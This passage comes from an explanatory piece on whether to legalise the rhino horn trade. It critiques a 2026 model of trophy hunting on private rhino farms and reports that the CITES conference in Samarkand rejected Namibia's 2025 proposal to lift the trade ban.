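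The history of the ban does not settle the dispute. African rhino numbers grew after consumer countries banned the trade, but poaching later surged while international trade was still illegal.

Another objection is that high prices would lead owners to sell too many animals. Glynatsi and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Crookes, although the 2016 paper they cite is about abalone. In Crookes's 2026 model of trophy hunting, rising trophy prices nearly wipe out the white rhinos on private land by about 2050 to 2055, even without poaching.

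That forecast is weak evidence against selling horn from living rhinos. The model lets the population grow by up to 100% a year, far faster than rhinos can breed. It also treats the farms as predators sharing one herd, so each new farm increases the share of all rhinos that hunters kill. Hunting can drive the modeled population to zero only if the number of farms rises from 300 to nearly 10,000. Real owners control their own herds and can refuse to sell a hunt. Still, the model shows what could happen if ownership were so insecure that the herds became open access.

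At the CITES conference in Samarkand in late 2025, Namibia proposed lifting the ban on international trade in black and white rhino horn. Members rejected both proposals, according to The Star's *Namibia loses bid to overturn ban on rhino horn trade* (2025). On 5 December they also adopted a decision directed at countries with illegal horn markets. CITES holds conferences every two or three years, so owners will probably be unable to sell horn abroad until at least late 2027.
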